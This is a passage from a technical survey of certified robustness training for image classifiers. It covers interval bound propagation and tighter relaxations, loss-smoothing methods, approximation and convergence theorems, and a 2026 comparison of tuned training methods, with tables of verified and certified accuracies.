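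They also offer a theoretical reason. Every relaxation in this family bounds a margin by a linear function of the image, g·x + b, where g and b depend on the weights. Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two nearby sets of weights. Two of the limit's three terms come from changes in g. IBP's flat lines make its bounds loose, but they also keep g at 0, so those two terms vanish and the loss is smoother.

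A limit on roughness does not prove that the other losses are rough, so that part of the argument depends on the measurements. Jovanović and colleagues also object that the theorem assumes a smoothness that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP lack, because their bounds are discontinuous. The theorem therefore does not cover CROWN-IBP, one of the two methods whose poor results Lee and colleagues set out to explain.

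To test their account, Lee and colleagues built a relaxation intended to be both tight and smooth. It works like CROWN-IBP but chooses the slopes of the lower lines differently. Setting every slope to 0 for unstable neurons had given a smooth loss, but the bound was too loose and the results were worse. The new method starts each slope at a random value between 0 and 1 and takes one gradient step that tightens the bound, large enough to push the slope to 0 or 1. Most slopes end at 0. The table gives verified errors for a small CIFAR-10 network, each computed with the bound used in training:

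| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | Polytope | Optimised slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% | 49.42% |
| 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% | 61.52% |
| 6/255 | 68.79% | 71.04% | 69.03% | 66.90% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% | 69.70% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% | 77.87% |

IBP is the worst of the four at 2/255 but beats both older relaxations at 6/255 and above. The optimised slopes give the lowest error at every radius except the smallest. The account predicts this, but the new bound is both tighter and smoother than CROWN-IBP's, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of tightness and smoothness.

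Zhang and colleagues had argued that CROWN-IBP's β schedule helps because the tight bound gives IBP a good starting point, but Lee and colleagues also credit the schedule's gradual shift to IBP's smoother loss. Both explanations fit the reported verified errors. At 8/255, the error was 66.94% when β fell to 0 and 73.34% when it stayed at 1. At 2/255, where tightness matters more, keeping β at 1 was better, with an error of 46.22% against 52.26%.

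### Smoothing the loss directly

If a rough landscape is the obstacle, smoothing it without changing the relaxation should help tight bounds. Balauca and colleagues tested this with Gaussian loss smoothing, which replaces the loss at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta + \delta)\big]$$

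They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original does not grow too fast, and that smoothing makes local minima less sharp. In the one-weight example, smoothing CROWN's bound with σ = 0.1 gives about 0.54 at w = 0, roughly halfway down the drop. The slope there is about −3.5, so the gradient now reflects the drop.

The value of σ matters. On a three-layer network trained with PGD, Balauca and colleagues found a spurious local minimum in the CROWN loss. The minimum remained at σ = 10⁻⁶ but disappeared at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and at 5 × 10⁻⁴ the whole loss curve was almost flat.

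Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so they estimate its gradient in two ways. Policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE) draws random changes δᵢ and compares the loss on either side of the current weights:

$$\nabla_\theta L_\sigma \;\propto\; \sum_i \delta_i\,\big[L(\theta+\delta_i) - L(\theta-\delta_i)\big]$$

PGPE needs no derivatives, so its gradient estimates reflect jumps in the loss. It is slow because each step takes 256 loss evaluations to explore only 128 directions, and even the three-layer network has 5,000 to 7,000 weights.

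Randomised gradient smoothing (RGS) averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights, which only doubles the computation. It cannot detect a jump, because the jump does not affect the gradient on either side. At w = 0 in the example, the average gradient is 0.5, while the true slope of the smoothed bound is −3.5. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss.

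The first test used the three-layer network and PGPE. All figures are certified accuracies from the complete verifier. (Balauca and colleagues use the name DeepPoly for a relaxation mathematically identical to CROWN.)

| Test set and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
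| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP has the best result in every row with ordinary gradients, while CROWN has the best with PGPE. This reversal is partly because PGPE makes IBP three to four points worse. Compared with IBP trained with ordinary gradients, CROWN with PGPE is 0.3 and 1.3 points better at the small radii and about three points or more worse at the large ones. The clearest sign that smoothing helps is in the second row, where CROWN gained 7.6 points. However, smoothing was not the only difference, because the PGPE runs started from networks trained with PGD and the others started from IBP initialisation.

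PGPE did best on a tiny MNIST network with 1,100 weights, where 128 directions cover more of the space. At ε = 0.1 it raised CROWN from 68.47% to 85.00%, compared with 82.46% for ordinary IBP. PGPE also allowed training with α-CROWN, which reached 85.15%. α-CROWN is a still tighter relaxation that optimises the lower slopes, and ordinary gradient training cannot use it directly.

Training takes a lot of computation for networks of this size. On CIFAR-10, the three-layer network needed 5.6 GPU-hours per epoch, or 840 for the full 150 epochs. In a separate MNIST experiment, PGPE with the usual 256 evaluations raised the starting network's certified accuracy from 94.02% to 94.19% in 304 GPU-hours. With 1,024 evaluations, it reached 94.50% in 1,192 GPU-hours.

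### Larger networks and larger radii

Because RGS takes far less computation, Balauca and colleagues could use it on five-layer networks. They compared it with MTL-IBP, a leading method that combines IBP with adversarial training. The certified accuracies on the smaller of two five-layer networks were:

| Test set and radius | IBP | CROWN, ordinary gradients | MTL-IBP | CROWN, RGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
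| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.82% | 95.95% | 96.25% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.36% | 53.16% | 53.81% | 54.91% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 87.71% | none given | 88.68% | 87.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.12% | none given | 29.62% | 25.25% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN was almost eight points ahead of IBP before smoothing, so the paradox of tighter bounds training worse did not arise there. Smoothing added another 1.75 points to CROWN and put it ahead of MTL-IBP.

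On the three-layer MNIST network at ε = 0.1, RGS raised CROWN from 90.04% to 91.88% and CROWN-IBP from 88.76% to 90.71%, but lowered IBP from 91.23% to 90.46%. It helped only the two relaxations with rough losses, which is some evidence that random weight shifts don't improve every kind of training regardless of the loss landscape. Since RGS cannot detect jumps, narrow local minima may have been a bigger obstacle than discontinuity.

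Smoothing was not enough at the large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CROWN with RGS scored almost four points lower than plain IBP. Starting from IBP-trained weights raised its score to 29.25%, only 0.13 points above the starting network. On MNIST at 0.3, the same approach gained about one point and matched MTL-IBP.

Network size also limits training with tighter bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached 59.34% with a wider five-layer network of 1.25 million weights, while IBP reached 55.99% with CNN7, which has 17.2 million weights. But MTL-IBP reached 63.24% with CNN7, and training CNN7 with CROWN was infeasible. Even the smaller five-layer network took about 350 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 with RGS, mostly to compute the CROWN bound, compared with one hour for IBP and a little over three for MTL-IBP on the same type of card.

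Balauca and colleagues speculate that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, so certification becomes too hard unless training restricts the network strongly. If so, a tight relaxation fails at large radii because it regularises too little, which is almost the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues had conjectured. The two groups may mean different kinds of restriction. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of the weights, whereas Balauca and colleagues argue that a stronger weight penalty would not be enough, because the penalty for MTL-IBP had already been tuned. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

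## What theory says about representation and convergence

IBP training may give a poor result because no network is both accurate and easy for IBP to certify, or because such a network exists but gradient descent fails to find it. Theorists have proved that suitable networks exist for any robust classifier, but the known way of building them needs far too many neurons to be practical. The one proof that IBP training succeeds covers only tiny perturbation radii.

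### Two networks for the same function

IBP's bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 after that. Both of these networks compute it:

$$n_1(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad n_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

For inputs in [0, 2], the true output range is [0, 1]. In n₁, the two ReLUs have the ranges [0, 2] and [0, 1], and IBP combines them into [−1, 2]. In n₂, the inner ReLU has the range [0, 2], so the input to the outer ReLU lies in [−1, 1]. The outer ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves the exact range [0, 1].

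Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, use the same function to introduce their theorem, which states that every continuous function has a network of the better kind. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any precision δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B inside that set,

$$[\,l+\delta,\; u-\delta\,] \;\subseteq\; n^{\mathrm{IBP}}(B) \;\subseteq\; [\,l-\delta,\; u+\delta\,]$$

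where l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B, and n^IBP(B) is the interval that IBP computes. The inclusion on the right matters most for certification, because it means that the IBP interval never extends more than δ beyond the true range. If the box is a single point, the theorem reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, by which neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

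Suppose a complete verifier proves a network robust on 9,000 test images. Each margin is then positive over the whole box around its image. Let γ be the smallest value that any margin takes over its box. Applying the theorem to the margins with δ below γ gives another network that IBP alone can certify on all 9,000 images. Baader and colleagues conclude that if training does not find such a network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

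### How the construction works

The absolute value |x| on [−1, 1] shows the main idea. Cut its range into N slices of height 1/N, and build a small network for each slice k from 0 to N − 1:

$$s_k(x) = \tfrac{1}{N} - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac{1}{N} - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac{k}{N}\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x-\tfrac{k}{N}\big)\Big)$$

Each slice s_k is 0 while |x| is below k/N, then rises with |x| until it reaches 1/N and stays there. The slices add up to |x|.

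IBP gives tight bounds on this sum for two reasons. The outer ReLU caps each slice at 1/N, so IBP cannot overestimate a slice by more than its height. All the slices also grow with |x|, so they reach their highest values at the same input, and adding their upper bounds introduces no extra error.

With N = 10 and the input interval [−0.55, 0.55], IBP gives the exact upper bound of 0.1 for each of the five lowest slices. The next slice reaches only 0.05, but IBP gives 0.1. The slices above it stay at 0. IBP's upper bound on the sum is therefore 0.6, while the true maximum is 0.55. For the simpler network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), IBP's upper bound is 1.1. On any interval inside [−1, 1], IBP's bounds for the sliced network are off by at most 1/(2N).

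Baader and colleagues do the same for functions of many inputs, using slices of height δ/2. To identify the inputs where f lies above a slice, they lay a grid over the input space, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. For each grid box where f is above the slice, they build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 inside the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points. They add up the bumps for each slice and cap the sum at 1.

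For an input box B, IBP then gives exactly 1 for slices well below the range of f on B and exactly 0 for slices well above it. The slices in between vary over their full height. Only two slices at each end of the range can have wrong bounds, by at most δ/2 each, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

### The size of these networks

The theorem does not bound the size of the network. Splitting each pixel's range in two for an MNIST image gives a grid of 2^784 cells, or about 10^236, and the construction may need bumps for a large share of them.

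Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020). They multiply the input of a function that levels off at both ends, such as the sigmoid, by a large number, so that it rises steeply enough to resemble a step, and they build the bumps from these steps. The ReLU levels off at only one end, so they first combine two ReLUs into a function that levels off at both. For ReLU networks with m inputs, this takes 4m + 2 neurons per bump, compared with 10m − 3 in the earlier construction. On MNIST this reduces a bump from 7,837 neurons to 3,138, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

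They also prove that a fast general method for estimating a network's output range is unlikely to exist. For networks whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1, finding the lowest and highest outputs to within δ is NP-hard for any δ below 1/2, so a fast method would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. If δ is at least 1/2, answering 1/2 for both is always accurate enough. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose highest output is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies it, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise.

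A fast way to convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds would solve this problem, since a single IBP pass over all inputs would give the range. Wang and colleagues conclude that building a certifiable network is hard even for someone who already has a robust one. Their result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the functions needed to classify images are among the hard ones, or that small certifiable networks for them don't exist.

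### A function that one hidden layer cannot bound tightly

The sliced network for |x| has two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, IBP's interval for |x| is always at least twice as wide as the true range, however many neurons the layer has.

To prove this, take any network with one hidden layer that equals |x| on [−1, 1], and write it as

$$f(x) = c + \sum_i v_i\,h_i(x), \qquad h_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i x + b_i)$$

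1. Each hidden neuron hᵢ either never falls or never rises as x increases. Its IBP interval over [−1, 1] therefore runs between hᵢ(−1) and hᵢ(1) and has width |hᵢ(1) − hᵢ(−1)|.
2. The output layer adds these widths, multiplied by the absolute values of its weights. The width of the output interval is

$$W = \sum_i |v_i|\,|h_i(1) - h_i(-1)|$$

3. Since hᵢ never turns back, its total change is the change from −1 to 0 plus the change from 0 to 1:

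$$W = \sum_i |v_i|\,|h_i(0) - h_i(-1)| + \sum_i |v_i|\,|h_i(1) - h_i(0)|$$

4. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$W \;\ge\; |f(0) - f(-1)| + |f(1) - f(0)| = 1 + 1 = 2$$

On [−1, 1], |x| has range [0, 1], which has width 1. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, but its IBP output interval has width 2. No network with one hidden layer that computes |x| has a narrower IBP interval.

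The same problem arises for networks that only approximate |x|. If the network is within δ of |x|, each term in step 4 is at least 1 − 2δ, so W is at least 2 − 4δ. The universal approximation theorem for IBP would require W to be at most 1 + 2δ, which is impossible for δ below 1/6. The interval version of the theorem therefore needs more than the one hidden layer that suffices for the classical version.

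Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a related result for classification. They place points on a line, two units apart, with labels that alternate between 1 and −1. If a network with one hidden layer outputs exactly these labels at the points, IBP can certify fewer than ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 of them at radius α. For α = 0.5, that is at most eight points. One hidden layer is enough to classify the points robustly if no IBP certificate is required.

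### Three points that no network can fully certify

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit on IBP for ReLU networks of any depth and width. Their example has three points at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one labeled positive and the others negative. Boxes of any radius below 1 around these points do not overlap, and the function 1 − |x| classifies all of them correctly. Yet no ReLU network has IBP certificates for all three points at every radius below 1.

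Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so it would have to be 0 at −1. By the same argument, it would be 0 at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points on a line, then some interval strictly between them has an IBP range that contains this output. So some interval inside (−1, 1) has an IBP range containing 0. A box around the middle point with a radius just below 1 covers this interval, so the box's IBP range also contains 0 and the certificate fails.

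The impossibility result does not contradict the universal approximation theorem, because the theorem allows a different network for each precision δ, and a stricter δ can have a larger network. The impossibility result requires one network to work for every radius below 1. As the radius approaches 1, the minimum of 1 − |x| on the middle box approaches 0, and so does the error allowed in the interval bound. Any fixed error is therefore eventually too large.

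The sliced network illustrates both results. Suppose the slices extend up to height 2, with N slices per unit of height, and the network outputs 1 minus their sum. IBP certifies the points −2 and 2 at every radius below 1, and the middle point at every radius below 1 − 1/(2N). The middle point's bound is 0.95 for N = 10 and 0.9995 for N = 1000, and it stays below 1 for every finite N.

Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation of why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then about 60% at best, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The results don't establish this explanation for deep networks, because benchmarks fix the radius in advance and a network needs certificates only at that radius. If images of different classes are more than twice the radius apart, their boxes don't touch, and the universal approximation theorem applies. Certification may need larger networks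 as the boxes get closer together, as happens in the sliced construction, but the three-point theorem doesn't establish how fast the size must grow.

### Whether tighter relaxations avoid the limit

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked which functions have a network with exact bounds on every box under different relaxations. The functions are continuous and consist of straight pieces, like those that ReLU networks compute. The table gives the results for functions of one input:

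| Relaxation | Functions that only rise or only fall | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with the same type of lower line for every neuron | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| Several neurons relaxed together | yes | yes | yes |

A network can build an increasing function from capped steps. Each step reaches its minimum at the left end of the interval and its maximum at the right end, so IBP can bound the function exactly. The function |x| is convex, but it falls and then rises, so IBP cannot bound it exactly.

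Tighter relaxations are also exact for more networks that compute the same function. For example, a convex function with 20 kinks can be written as a linear term plus one ReLU per kink, with each ReLU opening to the left or to the right. This gives 2^20 (about a million) networks, and the triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. With CROWN's flat lower line, only one network built purely from such ReLUs and a constant is exact. Baader and colleagues hypothesise that training with tighter relaxations could therefore find better networks if the optimisation problems were solved. Their proof that tighter relaxations are exact for more networks covers only functions of one input.

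With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation does not give exact bounds for the maximum of x and y. The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes this maximum exactly. If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the triangle's upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2, so the upper bound on the output is (x + y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, although the network's largest output is 1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2.

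Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box. They choose a region around a point where x = y, small enough that each neuron stays on, stays off, or switches exactly where x = y. On that region, they can replace the network with one of the form b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y) without loosening its bounds. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), and its bounds are not exact.

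This is surprising because exact bounds for the maximum are easy to compute by other means. The maximum never decreases when an input increases, so its values at the box's lowest and highest corners give its exact range. But the theorem again concerns exactness on every box. The triangle relaxation is at least as tight as IBP, so suitable networks have triangle bounds as close to exact as desired.

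### When IBP training provably succeeds

None of these results concerns gradient descent. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, gave the first proof that IBP training can reach a network certified on all its training data. They study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons that separates two classes:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r \cdot x)$$

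The output weights a_r are randomly set to 1 or −1, and both they and the radius ε stay fixed. The hidden weights w_r start at random standard normal values, and training adjusts only them, using gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent. The theorem also assumes that pixel values lie between ε and 1, and that no two training images can become multiples of each other within their perturbation boxes.

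Under these conditions, if ε is small enough and m is large enough, the IBP loss falls exponentially and IBP certifies every training image, with probability at least 1 − p. For n training images of d pixels, the main requirements are, leaving out constant factors,

$$\varepsilon \lesssim \frac{p^2\lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5}n^4}, \qquad m \gtrsim \left(\frac{d^{1.5}n^4}{p^2\lambda_0^2 - \varepsilon\, d^{2.5}n^4}\right)^2$$

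Here λ₀ is a positive number that depends on the data. These formulas follow from the steps of the proof, but the printed theorem differs from them slightly, including in a sign.

### The idea of the proof

Wang and colleagues track the lower bound on each training image's margin. A matrix H with one row and one column per image records how much training on one image raises the bound for another. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays well above zero, the loss falls exponentially.

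For a wide network with random weights, H is close to its average, whose smallest eigenvalue is λ₀. λ₀ is positive under the assumption that no two images become multiples of each other. H changes during training only as neurons switch on or off at the ends of their input intervals. In a wide network, each neuron's weights need to change only a little, so few neurons switch and H stays close to its initial value.

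The convergence proof requires the loss to fall far enough to certify every image before the weights have moved too far. The time available grows in proportion to √m, where m is the network's width. In ordinary training the starting loss does not grow with width, so a wide enough network always has enough time. In IBP training with perturbation radius ε, the starting loss includes a term proportional to ε√m, because the intervals of the hidden neurons add up without cancelling. Widening the network then increases the time available and the time needed at the same rate, so if ε is too large, the proof fails at any width.

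### How far the theorem is from practice

For MNIST, with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, if p, λ₀ and all the missing constants equal 1, the theorem requires ε to be at most about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ and the network to have roughly 10⁴⁷ hidden neurons. The usual test radii start at 0.1. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and training regularly succeeds when they fail. The networks used in practice also differ from the one in the theorem in that they are deeper, train all their layers, and use starting weights and ε schedules that keep the early intervals narrow.

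Wang and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the MNIST digits 2 and 5 apart, keeping ε fixed for all 70 epochs. At ε = 0.04, the IBP error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted on their graphics card. At larger values of ε, training ended with errors close to 50%, the level of guessing. They consider these results consistent with the theorem's limit on ε.

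The experiment is weak evidence for that limit, because 0.04 is about 25 orders of magnitude above it. The missing ramp-up is a simpler explanation for the failure, since every network trained without one in the 2018 ablation also failed. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, wider networks usually did slightly better when trained with gradual schedules.

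## Tuning sensitivity and how the methods compare in 2026

Poor settings can make IBP training fail on a problem that the bound would allow it to solve. The missing ramp-up may have caused such a failure in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Poor settings can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers tune their new methods carefully but often copy results for older methods from papers that used different tuning and a different verifier. Two studies have since tuned IBP and its successors on equal terms. Mao and colleagues used a grid of settings, and Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search.

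Both studies compare IBP and CROWN-IBP with later methods that also attack the images during training. These methods include SABR, which applies IBP to a small box around an attacked image, and MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the loss on an attacked image and the IBP loss, with weight α on the IBP loss.

### One code library and one verifier

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with IBP, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, SABR, MTL-IBP and two further methods, TAPS and STAPS, which use interval bounds in the first part of the network and an attack in the rest. They certified every network with the same complete verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each method they tried lists of values for the L1 penalty, the weight of the clean loss and the method's own settings, aiming for the highest certified accuracy. The table gives certified accuracy before and after re-tuning,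 for IBP and for the best of the four methods that use attacks:

| Test set and radius | IBP, published | IBP, re-tuned | Best attack-based method, published | Best attack-based method, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.39% | 98.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% |
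| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

At the large radii, re-tuning cut the newer methods' lead over IBP from about half a point to 0.15 points on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10. Differences this small are within the variation between runs. Over three random seeds at 8/255, IBP averaged 34.99% (standard deviation 0.28 points) and MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% (standard deviation 0.18). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the newer methods still led IBP by about eight points.

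Most of IBP's gain on MNIST at 0.3 came from tuning. The new code reached 93.18% with the published settings, compared with the published 93.10%, and 93.80% after tuning. Small changes in a single setting can matter as much as the choice of method. At 2/255, an L1 penalty with weight 10⁻⁶ raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, but a weight five times as large lowered it to 54.11%. At 8/255, the 10⁻⁶ penalty lowered it by almost a point.

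The newer methods depend much more on a complete verifier than IBP does. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the interval bound alone certified 54.22% of the test images for the IBP network, and the complete verifier certified 55.99%. For the MTL-IBP network, the interval bound certified 0.62%, the CROWN-IBP bound 23.31% and the complete verifier 64.41%. Without a complete verifier, the IBP network would therefore have the higher certified accuracy. Verifying the test set took about 75 hours for MTL-IBP and 36 hours for IBP.

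The methods also tend to succeed and fail on the same images. At 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 test images were certified for none of the six networks, and 2,268 were certified for all six. Mao and colleagues calculate that these numbers would have been about 766 and 18 if the networks had failed independently, and they suggest that some images are harder to certify whatever the training method.

### Comparing fronts instead of single networks

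Tuning for certified accuracy alone can lower clean accuracy. At 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network of Mao and colleagues had 57.11% certified and 67.60% clean accuracy, while the earlier one of Zhang and colleagues had 53.97% and 71.52%. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the result of comparing one network per method therefore depends on which trade-off each researcher happened to choose. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, which contains the networks that no other network of that method beats on one accuracy without losing on the other.

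To find the front for one method on one benchmark, they searched over all the training settings at once:

1. Choose ten combinations of settings at random and train CNN7 with each.
2. Measure clean accuracy on the test images, and certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers (IBP, then CROWN-IBP, then CROWN).
3. Fit one statistical model to each accuracy. The model predicts the result of untried settings and how uncertain the prediction is.
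4. Train the next network with the settings that the models expect to improve the front most, and update the models. Continue until the run has trained 100 networks.
5. Do three such runs with different random seeds and merge their fronts.
6. Certify the networks on the merged front with a complete verifier, αβ-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. If there are more than five networks, group those with nearly identical accuracies and verify one from each group.

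This gives 300 trained networks per method and benchmark, compared with up to 250 evaluations in the grid search of Mao and colleagues. The search covers 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP, and 14 each for SABR and MTL-IBP. The shared settings include the learning rate and its decay, the optimiser, the lengths of warm-up and ramp-up, the training radius, the L1 weight and the weight of the ramp-up penalties of Shi and colleagues. IBP and CROWN-IBP also have start and end values for κ, and CROWN-IBP has an end value for β. The search uses minimum target accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, to avoid spending time on useless networks.

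The fast verifiers do not always rank networks as the complete verifier does. Among the networks on the fronts, the two rankings were identical for IBP at 8/255, but their rank correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255, so the search may have missed good MTL-IBP networks. Using the complete verifier throughout the search would have taken too long. Verifying just the networks on MTL-IBP's final front at 2/255 took 1,315 hours, compared with 237 for the whole search. Kaulen and colleagues later found that a limit of 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts almost unchanged and cut the verification time to 208 hours.

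### Clean and certified accuracy by method

The table shows the grid search and the joint search side by side. For each method, Kaulen and colleagues picked a network from the front that compares well with the grid-search result, so each row shows one point on that front.

| Test set and radius | Method | Grid search, clean | Grid search, certified | Joint search, clean | Joint search, certified |
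|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.48% | 93.90% | 97.94% | 93.25% |
| | SABR | 98.66% | 93.68% | 98.75% | 93.55% |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 93.90% | 98.66% | 93.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
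| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

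The joint search did not improve the MNIST results much. Its limit of 300 seconds per image on MNIST may have lowered its certified accuracy slightly. Kaulen and colleagues think the methods have reached a ceiling on this benchmark.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the older methods improved but still trailed the newer ones. CROWN-IBP gained the most. Kaulen and colleagues report that its clean accuracy improved by nearly 6% over the best earlier result. In their table, the network they compare with Zhang and colleagues' has 76.78% clean accuracy and 59.86% certified accuracy, gains of 5.3 and 5.9 points.

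Better tuning probably explains only part of this gain. Zhang and colleagues trained a different architecture and certified it with the backward bound rather than a complete verifier. Mao and colleagues used CNN7 and a complete verifier, but they trained with loss fusion, which Kaulen and colleagues left out on CIFAR-10 because it gave worse results. Shi and colleagues also found that loss fusion gave worse results on a short schedule. On TinyImageNet, where training without it takes far more computation, the joint search raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by 2.4 points but its certified accuracy by only 0.06 points.

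When Kaulen and colleagues merged the fronts of all four methods at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks remained. SABR reached the highest clean accuracy, with one network at 83.10% clean and 60.03% certified. MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy, 64.61%, which was 0.12 points above SABR's best. The same two methods made up the merged front on TinyImageNet, where MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy was 1.8 points above SABR's.

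At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the merged front. IBP and CROWN-IBP did best where clean accuracy was high. One CROWN-IBP network had 61.43% clean and 28.72% certified accuracy, which beats SABR's most accurate network (59.12% and 28.68%) on both measures. IBP reached 62.20% clean accuracy, with 28.33% certified. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy, 35.74%, with 51.87% clean accuracy. IBP's highest certified accuracy was 35.35%, so four years of attack-based training had raised the best result by less than half a point at this radius.

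Differences between code libraries do not seem to explain the gains. Kaulen and colleagues retrained models with the published settings in their own library, and the results were mostly close to the published ones. The largest shortfall was 2.3 points of certified accuracy, for MTL-IBP at 8/255. If the library caused that shortfall, it would have lowered the joint search's results too.

### The κ transition

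Kaulen and colleagues also estimated the importance of each setting, measured as the share of the variation in predicted accuracy it explains. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, κ was among the most important settings on every benchmark. This contradicts what had become standard practice, which was to train on the bound alone, with κ at 0. The 2018 recipe lowered κ from 1 during the ramp-up, but Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues had dropped that transition.

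Mao and colleagues had some evidence for this. They tried constant clean-loss weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 0 was best for IBP and CROWN-IBP on all five benchmarks. The IBP networks from the joint search help explain the disagreement. In this table, the end value of κ is its start value times a factor chosen by the search, and the training radius is the test radius times another chosen factor.

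| Test radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | κ, start to end of ramp-up | Training radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 75.26% | 54.29% | 0.98 to 0.89 | 2.5/255 |
| 2/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% | 0.77 to 0.51 | 2.05/255 |
| 2/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% | 0.26 to 0.18 | 2/255 |
| 8/255 | 62.20% | 28.33% | 0.96 to 0.72 | 8.1/255 |
| 8/255 | 56.87% | 32.83% | 0.70 to 0.50 | 8/255 |
| 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% | 0.71 to 0.46 | 11.7/255 |

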